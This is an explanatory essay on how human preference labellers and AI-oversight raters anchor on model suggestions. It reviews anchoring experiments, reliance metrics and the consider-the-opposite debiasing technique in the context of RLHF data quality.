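# Consider-the-opposite debiasing and human raters who anchor on AI model answers

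## What it means for a rater to anchor on a model's answer

Consider-the-opposite is a technique from psychology in which people state reasons why an answer they have seen may be wrong before they give their own judgement. Psychologists first used it in the 1980s against several errors of judgement, and later tried it on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. AI developers face a related problem, because the people they pay to compare, score and check what AI models write often see a model's answer before they have settled on their own.

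### What raters do

In preference labelling, people say which of two or more model responses is better. A developer collects prompts (the questions and requests a user might send) and has a model write two responses to each. The labeller reads both, side by side, and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale that leaves out the tie, which forces a choice. Before training, developers often discard the strength of each preference and keep only which response the labeller preferred.

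*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how developers then use the labels. If several people judged the same responses, the developer combines their rankings. The developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response, and then adjusts the main model by trial and error until it produces responses that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the preferences.

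In the usual form of reward model, the scores r of two responses translate into a probability that people prefer the first:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of two points means A should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels, so a labeller who picks the worse response pushes the scores in the wrong direction, and the calculation can't detect the mistake. Hiring more labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions may correlate labellers' judgements and so shrink the effective sample. Showing every labeller a suggestion from the same model creates such a shared condition.

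Developers also use comparisons to test models. Arena, a public website, shows visitors responses from two models and ranks the models by visitors' preferences.

Oversight is the broader task of checking what an AI system says or does, in training, evaluation or use. An oversight rater usually faces a question with a right answer, such as whether a claim is true or whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, built a platform for this kind of work and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. Each rater saw one item at a time, gave an answer and reported their confidence on a five-point scale. The researchers then took the most common answer among three raters as the human "committee" verdict.

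People no longer do most of this work, and the obvious reason is price. According to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book, one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. AI has largely taken over the writing of example answers for training, according to Lambert's lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, but the picture is mixed for preferences, and the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know what share of the labels behind the latest models comes from people and what share from AI. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of a chapter of Lambert's book, describes a common arrangement in which people label the hard or sensitive cases and AI judges label the bulk.

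Hiring roughly supports this. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported in October that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, and that AI labs also wanted doctors and engineers to teach and grade models. Mercor, one of the companies that supply these workers, says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, according to the Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026). One worker in the feature rated chatbot conversations on how well the bot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Others on the platform write model answers or grading criteria, so not all of the 30,000 are preference labellers.

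If raters mostly get the hard cases, they are judging the ones they are least able to check unaided. Those are probably also the cases where they are most tempted to accept a model's confident answer.

### Anchoring on a number

An anchor is a value or answer that a person sees before making a judgement and that shifts their judgement towards it. In the standard demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65, as Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* Each participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. Paying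 participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

The experiment is clean because the wheel obviously provided no information about the United Nations, so any influence it had on people's estimates was a mistake. A model's answer, by contrast, usually carries some information, so following it can be sensible.

Tversky and Kahneman also produced the effect without supplying an anchor. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw it written from 1 up to 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, but not far enough.

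Later researchers found anchoring in many kinds of judgement. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, lists studies on topics ranging from the mean temperature in Antarctica to the likelihood of nuclear war, as well as on prices, legal judgements and negotiations. In almost all of these studies, people had to give an amount. Raters labelling preferences mostly don't, and whether the findings apply to them depends a good deal on how they come to see the model's answer.

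### Three ways a model's answer reaches a rater

The simplest case is a suggested label, meaning a label or score that a model produces and the rater sees before deciding. For example, a rater opens an item and finds "8 out of 10" already in the box, but can change it. One method that Shi and colleagues tested is similar to this. A model split each task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, and the rater edited those and supplied the rest. On one set of factual questions, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers.

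A suggested score is very similar to the number from the wheel of fortune. The rater sees it before answering on the same scale, and can adjust too little from it. A suggested category such as "unsafe" is less similar, because there are no values between "unsafe" and "safe".

A model's answer may also come from an AI assistant, a second model that advises the rater with a verdict or critique, such as "Response B is better, because response A gets the dosage wrong." The rater can accept or reject "B is better" but can't adjust it slightly. Collins raises this difficulty about an experiment in which online workers saw an AI's recommendation when predicting whether students would pass a class. The experimenters could observe only whether a worker disagreed with the AI, so they could not distinguish a worker who started from the AI's answer and adjusted too little from one who deferred to it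 unless something looked clearly wrong. Both might loosely be called anchoring, but a remedy for the first may not work on the second.

The third route is easy to overlook because the answer is part of the response the rater is judging. Suppose a response states that a treaty dates from 1867. A rater who half remembered 1871 may now believe 1867 and prefer that response for being correct. The claim has changed the rater's belief about the treaty, and that belief has decided the label. The claim has not anchored the label directly, since the label is about which response is better. Of the three routes, this one looks least like the wheel. It is also the hardest to block, because a developer can hide a suggested score, or hold back an assistant's verdict until the rater has committed to an answer, but cannot hide the response being judged.

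Order matters within a response too. Lambert mentions "prefix bias", in which the beginning of a response has an outsized effect on which response people prefer. This looks similar to what the students did when they multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest, but the two may have different causes.

The experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests how much a rater's independence matters. Working without help, the human committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, and these items are the reason to employ human raters. Other raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong, committee accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On the questions Sonnet had got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with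 the help. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but the researchers treat the comparisons as observational and claim no causal effect, so the results do not establish that anchoring occurred.

### The instruction and its neighbours

The technique goes back to Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, who tried it on the way people take in new evidence about social issues and the way they test their impressions of someone's personality. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, turned it against numeric anchors. Their experimenter took a ten-year-old car to mechanics and dealers, named a price he thought it should sell for, and asked half of them, "What would you say argues against this price?" Only then did he ask for their own estimate. (He also told them that a friend of his had found the price too high, or too low, so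 they heard a scrap of somebody else's dissent along with the request.)

In its general form the instruction is: *Before you give your own judgement, state the reasons why the answer you have just seen may be wrong.* For a rater who sees a suggested score, it could read:

> The model gave this response 8 out of 10. What argues against an 8? Write down your reasons, then enter your own score.

And for a labeller who has to choose between two responses:

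> The assistant prefers response A. Write down the reasons why response A may be the worse of the two, then make your choice.

With the second version, a labeller who argues only for B could miss that the two responses may be equally good, or bad in different ways. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that people can debias their judgements by considering any plausible alternative, not only the exact opposite. On that view, a labeller could just as well ask what would make the pair a tie. When there is no assistant and the labeller anchors on a claim inside a response, there is no verdict to argue against, so the instruction has to name the claim instead, for example *What reasons are there to think that the treaty does not date from 1867?* A person or program must first choose which claim to question.

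Several other measures resemble consider-the-opposite and can be confused with it. The most familiar is a warning about bias, which leaves raters to work out how to correct for it, and they generally do this badly. Lord and colleagues found that considering the opposite corrected people's judgements more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Warnings work even less well against anchors. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer cite earlier experiments in which people learned in advance that a number would distort their estimate, and in which direction, but were anchored just as much. They suggest that people need to know the size of the distortion as well as its direction to correct for it. People can list arguments against the number without knowing either.

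Friction is any step that slows a person down before they can accept advice, such as a delay or a required first answer. Consider-the-opposite is a form of friction because writing down reasons takes time, but it also directs the rater's thinking, while a ten-second delay leaves the rater free to think about anything. A trial that compares written reasons with no extra step therefore cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the pause.

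In an opposing case, a machine supplies arguments or evidence against an answer, and the rater only reads them. This saves the rater from writing them and can provide facts the rater would never have thought of, which helps on difficult material. But it also gives the rater a second machine-written answer, which is as easy to rely on as the first. In consider-the-opposite, raters have to think of the reasons themselves, so the technique can do little for a rater who cannot think of any.

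The mechanics had a single number to argue against, years of experience with cars, and the car in front of them. A preference labeller may have two long responses on an unfamiliar subject and limited time for each comparison. No trial seems to have tested the technique on paid preference labellers, so we have to rely on related studies to judge whether arguing against a model's answer would reduce anchoring enough under those conditions to justify the time.

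## When following a model's answer is a mistake, and how to measure it

A model's answer usually gives a rater some information, unlike the number on a wheel of fortune. So we need to know when following the model does harm before asking whether consider-the-opposite would help.

### The case for following the model

Collins argues against the word "bias" here and treats an AI's answer as a prior, the belief a person starts from before looking at the details of a case. Ordinary anchors can be useful in the same way. Someone bidding for a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and add something for the extra room. In the experiment on predicting whether students would pass a class, the researchers told workers that the AI was 85% accurate, when its real accuracy on the main task was about 60%. Where the AI was wrong, the workers did worse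 than people without it, but Collins thinks they behaved reasonably given the stated accuracy. Collins also noticed that whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong recommendations made them less likely to follow correct ones too, so overall accuracy barely changed.

Collins also makes the stronger claim that people usually anchor on AI too little. Part of the evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016). They asked 288 people in a university lab to predict the percentile ranks of 20 real high school seniors on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. The participants knew that a statistical model's predictions for the same task were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use either the model's forecasts unaltered or only their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up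 to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

Another group saw the model's forecast for each student before entering their own, and could depart from it as much as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average, compared with 18.66 for people who forecast without seeing it. Dietvorst and colleagues describe this as anchoring. It helped the group make smaller errors and earn larger bonuses than the people who had faced the all-or-nothing choice, and nobody's average error exceeded 28 percentiles.

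Collins reanalyzed the data to see whether people who took the model's forecasts then improved on them. Those who could shift each forecast by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as the model alone, and those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts did worse. These people had chosen the model, so they may not be typical. They also saw the same nine facts that the model used, so they had little reason to overrule it. A rater who reads two responses, by contrast, may well have information that the model lacks.

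The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever had done better alone, the people or the AI.

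The result depended largely on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, and when people were better, the two together did better than people alone by 0.46. One research team found both patterns with the same set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

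Preference labelling belongs with the decision tasks in this analysis, which showed an average loss of 0.27, because people choose from a fixed set of options. Results varied widely between experiments, and the AI systems in them are now old. Models have improved since then and people presumably haven't, so the AI is probably stronger in more cases now.

### What the developer is paying for

Even if Collins is right that raters should anchor more, stronger anchoring can raise a weak rater's accuracy only to the model's level. A rater who anchors completely gives the model's answer every time, and the developer could have got that answer from the model for far less money. A developer who pays for human judgement needs the rater to be right on at least some of the items that the model gets wrong.

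Shi and colleagues use two measures for this. "Opportunity" is the share of all items on which the human answer would correct a model error, which was 12.7% for unaided committees and Sonnet. "Risk" is the share on which it would replace a correct model answer with a wrong one, which was 15.5%. Someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of items, well above Sonnet's own score. But the selection rules that the researchers tried did slightly worse on average than the better single source. If a rater has already copied the model's mistake, both answers are wrong and no selection rule can help.

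Some errors also do more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth keeping people involved in radiology or bail decisions, even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they catch rare mistakes that would be very harmful. Something similar probably holds for training data, because mistakes that many labellers copy from one model don't average out.

### Splitting accuracy by whether the model was right

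A single accuracy figure can't show whether raters are catching errors. Researchers can instead report two figures, the rater's accuracy on items the model got right and the rater's accuracy on items it got wrong. If the model is right with probability p, then:

overall accuracy = p × (accuracy where the model is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy where the model is wrong)

A rater who accepts everything scores 100% on the first figure and zero on the second, so neither figure is much use alone. Both also need a comparison with raters who saw no suggestion. Items the model gets wrong are often hard for people too, so a low score on them doesn't prove that the model's answers misled anyone.

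Now suppose that a debiasing measure raises accuracy by g points where the model is wrong and lowers it by l points where the model is right. The net change is:

(1 − p)g − pl

The measure breaks even when g/l = p/(1 − p). The table shows the results for a measure that gains 20 points on the model's errors and loses 3 points on its correct answers.

| Model's accuracy (p) | Model errors per 1,000 items | Break-even g/l | Net change in correct judgements per 1,000 |
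|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 1.5 | +62 |
| 0.653 (Sonnet in Shi and colleagues) | 347 | 1.9 | +50 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 9 | −7 |
| 0.97 | 30 | 32 | −23 |

A change that gains 20 points when the model is wrong and loses 3 when it is right stops being worthwhile once the model is right about 87% of the time. The gain g and the loss l would probably also change with the model's accuracy p, because raters learn how far to trust a model. The formula also works for harmful changes. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were less accurate on Sonnet's errors and more accurate elsewhere, for a net fall of 0.8 points.

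The relevant p is the model's accuracy on the items that raters see. If developers send people mainly the hard cases, p could be far below the model's general accuracy, which favours debiasing. A developer could also use debiasing only where the model seems unsure. Sonnet's stated confidence would be a rough guide. Given one of its correct answers and one of its wrong ones, it reported more confidence in the correct one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If missing a model error is c times as bad as spoiling a correct answer, the break-even ratio falls to p/(c(1 − p)), so with p at 0.9 and c at 9, debiasing needs to gain only as many points as it loses.

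Researchers can also record each rater's answer before and after the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes. A rater who was right and then sees wrong advice can keep the first answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). A rater who was wrong and then sees correct advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep the first answer (incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance).

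*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) turns similar categories into two rates: how often people follow advice that would improve their answer, and how often they resist advice that wouldn't. The scheme also works for numerical estimates. If a response deserves 5 out of 10 and the rater's first score was 9, moving to a suggested 7 counts as good reliance even though 7 is wrong. But the before-and-after design requires a first answer, which adds friction and may change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

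### Following too often, or on the wrong items

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out a common definition, in which over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice. By this definition, a rater who knows nothing about a subject and follows a model that is right nine times in ten over-relies whenever the model is wrong, even though the rater has no better strategy.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this kind of scoring "outcome-graded" and recommends judging the strategy instead. In its example, two people classify images into 1,000 categories, and both can always tell whether the AI is correct. Both get near-perfect marks for reliance, but one has an expected accuracy of 82% and the other 55% because they differ in what they do after rejecting the AI's answer.

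Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition can also contradict itself. When people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to be under-relying. Yet researchers often find that most of the losses in such experiments come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. This matters for Collins's claim that anchors are usually too weak, because that claim rests partly on people doing worse than the AI alone.

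Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating how often a person follows the AI from which items they follow it on. They define reliance as the probability of taking the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Then they calculate how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would take it. They call the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely "reliance loss". The remaining loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong items at a given rate, is "discrimination loss".

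They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their losses came from following it on the wrong questions.

A second reanalysis is more relevant to anchoring. Participants had predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the case and the AI's prediction together. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first lost less through relying on the AI at the wrong rate, but slightly more through failing to tell when to rely on it. Holding back the AI's answer seems to have made people follow it at a more sensible rate without helping them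 see when it was wrong. Consider-the-opposite could have the same limitation if it makes raters more sceptical in general but no better at spotting errors.

### How much weight a suggestion deserves

Raters who choose between two responses can't move partway towards a suggestion, but a suggestion can still change how likely they are to pick each response. A simple model illustrates this, using invented values rather than data on raters.

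log-odds of picking response A = e + b × s

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means an even chance and positive values favour A. The rater's own evidence is e. The model's suggestion, s, is +1 if the model suggested A and −1 if it suggested B. The weight the rater gives the suggestion is b.

Suppose the model identifies the better response with probability p, whichever response that is, and that, given which response is better, its suggestion is independent of the rater's evidence. By Bayes' rule, a suggestion of A should multiply the odds on A by p/(1 − p). So the right weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.4 when p is 0.6 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. A rater with b = 1 gives the suggestion too much weight when p is 0.6 and too little when p is 0.9.

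For example, suppose a rater's own reading favours B, with e at −0.8. Alone, this rater would pick A 31% of the time. If the model suggests A, a rater with b = 1 picks it 55% of the time. The right figure would be 40% if the model is 60% accurate and 80% if it is 90% accurate. The rater behaves the same way in both cases, so we can't call the behaviour over-reliance or under-reliance without knowing how accurate the model is.

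Consider-the-opposite could change either e or b. If a labeller finds a real flaw in the suggested response, e changes for that pair and the choice improves. If the exercise only makes the labeller distrust the model, b falls for every pair, which helps when the model is weak but hurts when it is strong.

The equation also has the same form as the reward model's, with e + b × s in place of the difference between the two scores. If every labeller sees the same suggestion, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will include b × s in its scores, so it will have learned partly from the AI model's suggestion even though it appears to have learned only from people.

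The assumption of independence is doubtful, and an experiment on radiologists shows why this matters. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports how 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The paper fits a similar equation, scaled so that weights of 1 on the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own would be correct if the two were independent. The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist. Because the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, these weights appear to strongly support Collins.

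Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, and it made their judgements worse when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. Someone who has already noticed a shadow on the lung should learn less from a second reader who noticed the same shadow. The radiologists could therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still move in the wrong direction on particular cases. Similar overlap is likely in preference labelling, because a confident tone or tidy layout may sway both the model's judgement and the labeller's.

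### Preferences without a correct answer

All this assumes someone can say which answer was right. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose reference answers were at least 90% accurate, so their results come from tasks whose answers can be checked. Many preference labels have no reference answer. For example, two condolence letters may both be free of errors, and people may differ over which they prefer.

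A developer can still randomly assign some labellers to work without suggestions. Suppose half of this group prefers response A, while 62% of labellers choose A after the model suggests it. The suggestion has shifted choices by 12 percentage points, or, very roughly, a b of 0.5. With enough labellers, this is solid evidence that the suggestion affects choices.

Comparing labellers' choices with and without the assistant can show that it shifted them, but not whether the shift was an improvement. The percentages would look the same whether the assistant pointed out a wrong dosage in response B that unaided readers had missed or the labellers just deferred to it. The developer also can't treat the unaided choices as correct, since unaided people may share a weakness, such as a liking for long answers.

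Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to judge each case. They averaged the five probabilities, counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%, and measured accuracy as agreement with this panel. Most of their findings required the panel, because comparison with an unaided group alone could only have shown that radiologists moved towards the AI. A developer could similarly give a panel of experts more time and hide the model's suggestion from them.

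A panel makes sense when one answer is better than another even if nobody can look it up, as with which response gives safer medical advice, but it makes less sense for questions of taste. If 60% of people prefer one poem and 40% the other, the developer wants to learn that split. If a model's suggestion shifts it to 80 to 20, the developer loses that information, even though no labeller has made an identifiable mistake. Collins's argument is weakest here, because labellers know their own reaction to a poem better than a model does.

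## Experiments on arguing against an anchor

Psychologists tried arguing against an answer as a cure for overconfidence before they tried it on anchors. In 1980, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer trivia questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The estimates were too high, but they came down when people had to give reasons they might be wrong. Having to give reasons they might be right made no difference. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, take this to mean that people think of supporting reasons anyway and usually neglect opposing ones.

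Like preference labellers, the people in this experiment had picked an answer, and the exercise made them less sure of it. But a labeller can become less sure that response A is better and still choose A. If the developer then discards the strength of the preference, the drop in confidence doesn't change the label.

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston extended the idea from trivia to convictions. In one of their experiments, people with firm views on capital punishment read research about it and had to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Chapman and Johnson connect this work to an experiment in which people read evidence that either risk-takers or cautious people make good firefighters. Even after the experimenters admitted that they had made the evidence up, it kept influencing what people believed, perhaps because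 they had thought of their own reasons why it would be true. In later work, asking people whether they could argue for the other side weakened such beliefs. Similarly, telling a labeller to ignore a wrong date in a response may not be enough if the labeller has already found reasons to believe it.

### Three explanations of anchoring

How much it should help to argue against an anchor depends on why anchors work. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor, adjust, and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems acceptable. To estimate the freezing point of vodka, for example, someone might start from 0°C and work downwards, knowing that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than water. If so, reasons against the anchor should help when they rule out the values near it, because the person then has to keep adjusting.

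Mussweiler and colleagues object that people have no reason to adjust from an anchor they find plausible, yet plausible anchors also shift estimates. Chapman and Johnson describe a more direct test by Jacowitz and Kahneman, who collected unaided answers to questions such as the height of Mount Everest. They chose two anchors for each question, a low value that 15% of people had gone below and a high value that 15% had gone above. They then asked other people whether the true figure was higher or lower than one of these anchors. Far more than 15% said it was lower than the low anchor, or higher than the high one. These people had not yet produced an estimate, so they had nothing to adjust. The result also suggests that an anchor can change a choice between two options, which is the kind of answer a preference labeller gives.

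Another explanation is that people read the anchor as a hint. They assume that nobody would mention a number without a reason, so they stay close to it. On this view, the question "What argues against this price?" is a second hint, and it should reduce anchoring even in someone who can't think of a single argument. By the same logic, asking for reasons in favour of the anchor should strengthen anchoring. Neither request should matter much if people know that the number is random.

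Mussweiler and Strack developed a third explanation, selective accessibility, in which people judge whether a quantity is above or below an anchor by considering whether it might equal the anchor and recalling facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind most easily when they make their own estimate. In one experiment, some people judged whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, and others judged it against 20,000. Those given the higher price were quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and those given the lower price were quicker to recognise words such as "VW". If this explanation is right, arguing against the anchor should help by bringing neglected facts to mind, but only for people who know such facts.

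If anchoring works by bringing to mind facts that fit the anchor, as selective accessibility holds, then people with more facts in mind should be easier to anchor. Chapman and Johnson tested this by having some students list things they did that helped or harmed their health, and others list things that made them more or less vulnerable to crime. The students who had listed health habits were later more strongly anchored on a question about deaths from heart disease and cancer. A similar difference on a crime question was too small to be statistically significant. So having raters think about a subject in general before they see a model's answer may not protect them from anchoring, and could even make it worse.

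### Reasons for the anchor and reasons against it

Chapman and Johnson could test the hint explanation because they asked some people to argue *for* the anchor. In spring 1993, they asked 172 students how likely US troops were to go to the former Yugoslavia for military action within a year. The students first said whether the likelihood was above or below an anchor of either 30% or 70%. Before giving their own estimates, some wrote a reason that agreed with the anchor, some wrote one that contradicted it, and the rest wrote no reason.

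Students who wrote no reasons gave average estimates of 53.5% after the high anchor and 29.5% after the low one. The anchoring index is the gap between the estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the gap between the anchors themselves, so it is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if estimates move one for one with it. For these students it was 24/40, or 0.60. Students who wrote reasons against the anchor averaged 41.5% and 35.3%, an index of about 0.15. Students who wrote reasons in favour averaged 46.0% and 28.8%, an index of 0.43, and the difference from 0.60 could easily be chance. This goes against the hint explanation, under which being asked to support the anchor should have strengthened its effect.

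They repeated the experiment during the 1996 presidential primaries, using the last two digits of each student's social security number as the anchor. Students compared this number with the probability that a Republican would win the election. For every extra point in the anchor, estimates rose by 0.31 points among students who gave no reason, 0.27 among those whose reason agreed with the anchor, and 0.11 among those whose reason contradicted it.

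Fifteen percent of the students thought their social security number was informative about the election. They were anchored more strongly than the others, but the others were anchored too. In a related experiment on the price of a lottery ticket, the difference was, if anything, in the opposite direction. So anchoring doesn't seem to require people to treat the anchor as a hint about the answer, though doing so could strengthen the effect. Hints probably matter more for raters than for these students, because a model's suggested label really is a hint.

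Both experiments may overstate how well the technique works. Chapman and Johnson dropped 13 students from the 1993 analysis for not writing any reasons. They dropped 28 from the 1996 analysis for not following instructions, including students who left the reason out or wrote something like "I don't know about politics". We wouldn't expect the exercise to help people who can't think of an objection, but a developer can't drop their labels so easily.

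Chapman and Johnson ran the experiment that looks most like comparing responses. They showed 24 students a very good or very bad apartment and asked for the highest rent they would pay for a second one. Both apartments came with short descriptions of distance, appearance and safety. Before naming a rent, one group picked the feature on which the two apartments were most similar, another picked the feature on which they were most different, and a third picked the feature in between. The group that picked the most different feature showed no reliable anchoring, while the other two groups did.

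The software also recorded how long the students looked at each feature. In the "similar" group, students spent 1.94 seconds on the best feature of the apartment they were pricing when the anchor was a very good apartment, and 1.42 seconds when it was a bad one. In the "different" group, the pattern reversed, with 1.32 seconds for the good anchor and 2.05 for the bad one. A quick question had changed what people read, which is attractive for labelling because a labeller has the material on the screen and could answer such a question in seconds. But each group had only about eight students, and a response several pages long does not divide neatly into three features.

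### Sixty car experts

In a 2000 paper in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested whether arguing against an anchor would help experts, who have more knowledge to draw on than students guessing about elections. They recruited 44 mechanics and 16 car dealers, all with more than five years in the trade. The experimenter showed them a dented 1987 Opel Kadett that had been driven 160,000 kilometres and asked whether it was still worth repairing. He suggested a price of about 2,800 marks to half of the experts and about 5,000 to the other half, and asked whether that price was too high or too low. Half of each group had to argue against the suggested price. The experts had some reason to take the question seriously because they believed that they were talking to a customer and might get a repair job.

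| | Mean estimate after 5,000 marks | Mean estimate after 2,800 marks | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Counterarguments | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 | 0.16 |

The anchors were 2,200 marks apart, so the index is 1,043/2,200 (0.47) without counterarguments and 347/2,200 (0.16) with them. Arguing removed about two thirds of the gap, a reduction similar to Chapman and Johnson's. But each average in the table comes from only 15 people, and the test statistics in the article imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.62 for the fall in the index. The technique probably reduced the gap, but the experiment gives only a very rough estimate of how much.

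A smaller gap also doesn't have to mean better estimates. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if the owner sold it to a dealer and 4,500 if he bought it from one. Arguing against the price they heard brought both groups closer to 3,300, but it moved the experts who heard the high price further from 4,500, so whether their estimates improved depends on which value is right.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer considered whether politeness could explain the result. A mechanic may not want to insult a potential customer by naming a price far below the customer's own, and a request for counterarguments gives him permission to do so. But arguing also raised the estimates after the low price, and customers aren't offended to hear that their car is worth more than they thought, so politeness can't explain the whole result. The remark about the experimenter's friend is harder to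 rule out as an explanation, because only the counterargument group heard it and they may have given the friend's opinion some weight. A better test would have included a third group that heard about the friend but wasn't asked to argue.

### Arguments that push whatever the anchor

In the car experiment, everyone asked for arguments had to argue against the price they had just heard. In a second experiment, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer varied the anchor and the direction of the arguments separately. They asked 31 students how likely Chancellor Helmut Kohl was to win the next German election, and how likely the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine was to become a candidate. Each student saw an anchor of 80% on one question and 20% on the other, and was told that a mechanism like a wheel of fortune had chosen the anchors. A third of the students then listed three arguments that the event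 would happen, another third listed three arguments that it wouldn't, and the rest listed none.

The table shows the average estimates in standard deviations above or below the mean for each question.

| Anchor | No arguments | Three arguments that it would happen | Three arguments that it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.37 | +0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.12 | −0.67 |
| Gap | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

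Both arguments and anchors moved the estimates, but arguing did not significantly shrink the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors. The two effects added together. With 10 or 11 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in the gap, and 0.41 does look smaller than 0.76. Still, the result suggests another reading of the car experiment. If arguing against a high price lowers an estimate by 350 marks and arguing against a low price raises it by 350, the gap narrows by 700 marks even if the anchor's own effect is unchanged. This could explain the fall in the index from 0.47 to 0.16.

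If arguing against an anchor only pushes estimates in the other direction, the push may be too small or too large. On the election questions, students who argued against their anchor overshot on average. Those who had seen 80% ended up at −0.26 and those who had seen 20% ended up at +0.12, so the group with the high anchor gave the lower estimates. The difference may be due to chance in groups this small, but overshooting should be expected whenever the arguments shift estimates more than the anchor did.

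The same thing could happen with labels. In the equation for a labeller's choice, b is the weight that the labeller gives to a model's suggestion. A labeller who has a b of 0.5 and otherwise finds two responses equally good will pick the suggested one 62% of the time. If arguing against the suggestion subtracts 1 from b, b becomes −0.5 and the labeller will pick the suggested response 38% of the time, which is as strong a bias against the suggestion as the labeller previously had towards it. If the model is right nine times in ten, its suggestion should get a weight of about 2.2, so the labeller's original weight was already too low and the new one is even further off.

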